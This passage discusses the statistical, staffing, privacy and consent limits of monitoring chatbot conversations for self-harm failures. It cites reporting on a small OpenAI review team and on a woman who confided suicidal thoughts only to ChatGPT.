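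If 4 in 100,000 replies fail on self-harm, a developer would need to grade about 590,000 replies from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had doubled. People can't read that many. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages in ChatGPT. Automated graders can process 590,000 replies, though people still have to check a sample.

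Users may not want anybody to read these conversations. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. Monitoring might let a company help someone like her, but it might also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot, particularly if they fear what the company will do. When OpenAI detects users planning to harm others, for example, it sends their conversations to human reviewers who can ban accounts.

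Asking for consent protects privacy but makes the sample less representative. The Ash audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data, and OpenAI's study excluded temporary chats and users who had opted out. People with the most sensitive problems may be the most likely to make those choices. Stamatis and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to people with acute psychosis or mania, or to those who have recently left psychiatric care. Ash's low failure rate is also weak evidence of how often general chatbots fail, because they have different users, training and safeguards.

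Even complete monitoring would show only what happened in the conversation. If a user stops writing, the developer usually can't tell whether they called a friend, fell asleep or hurt themselves. Similarly, a user who asks for a hateful post and gets one may be satisfied, and the harm begins when they publish it somewhere the developer can't see.
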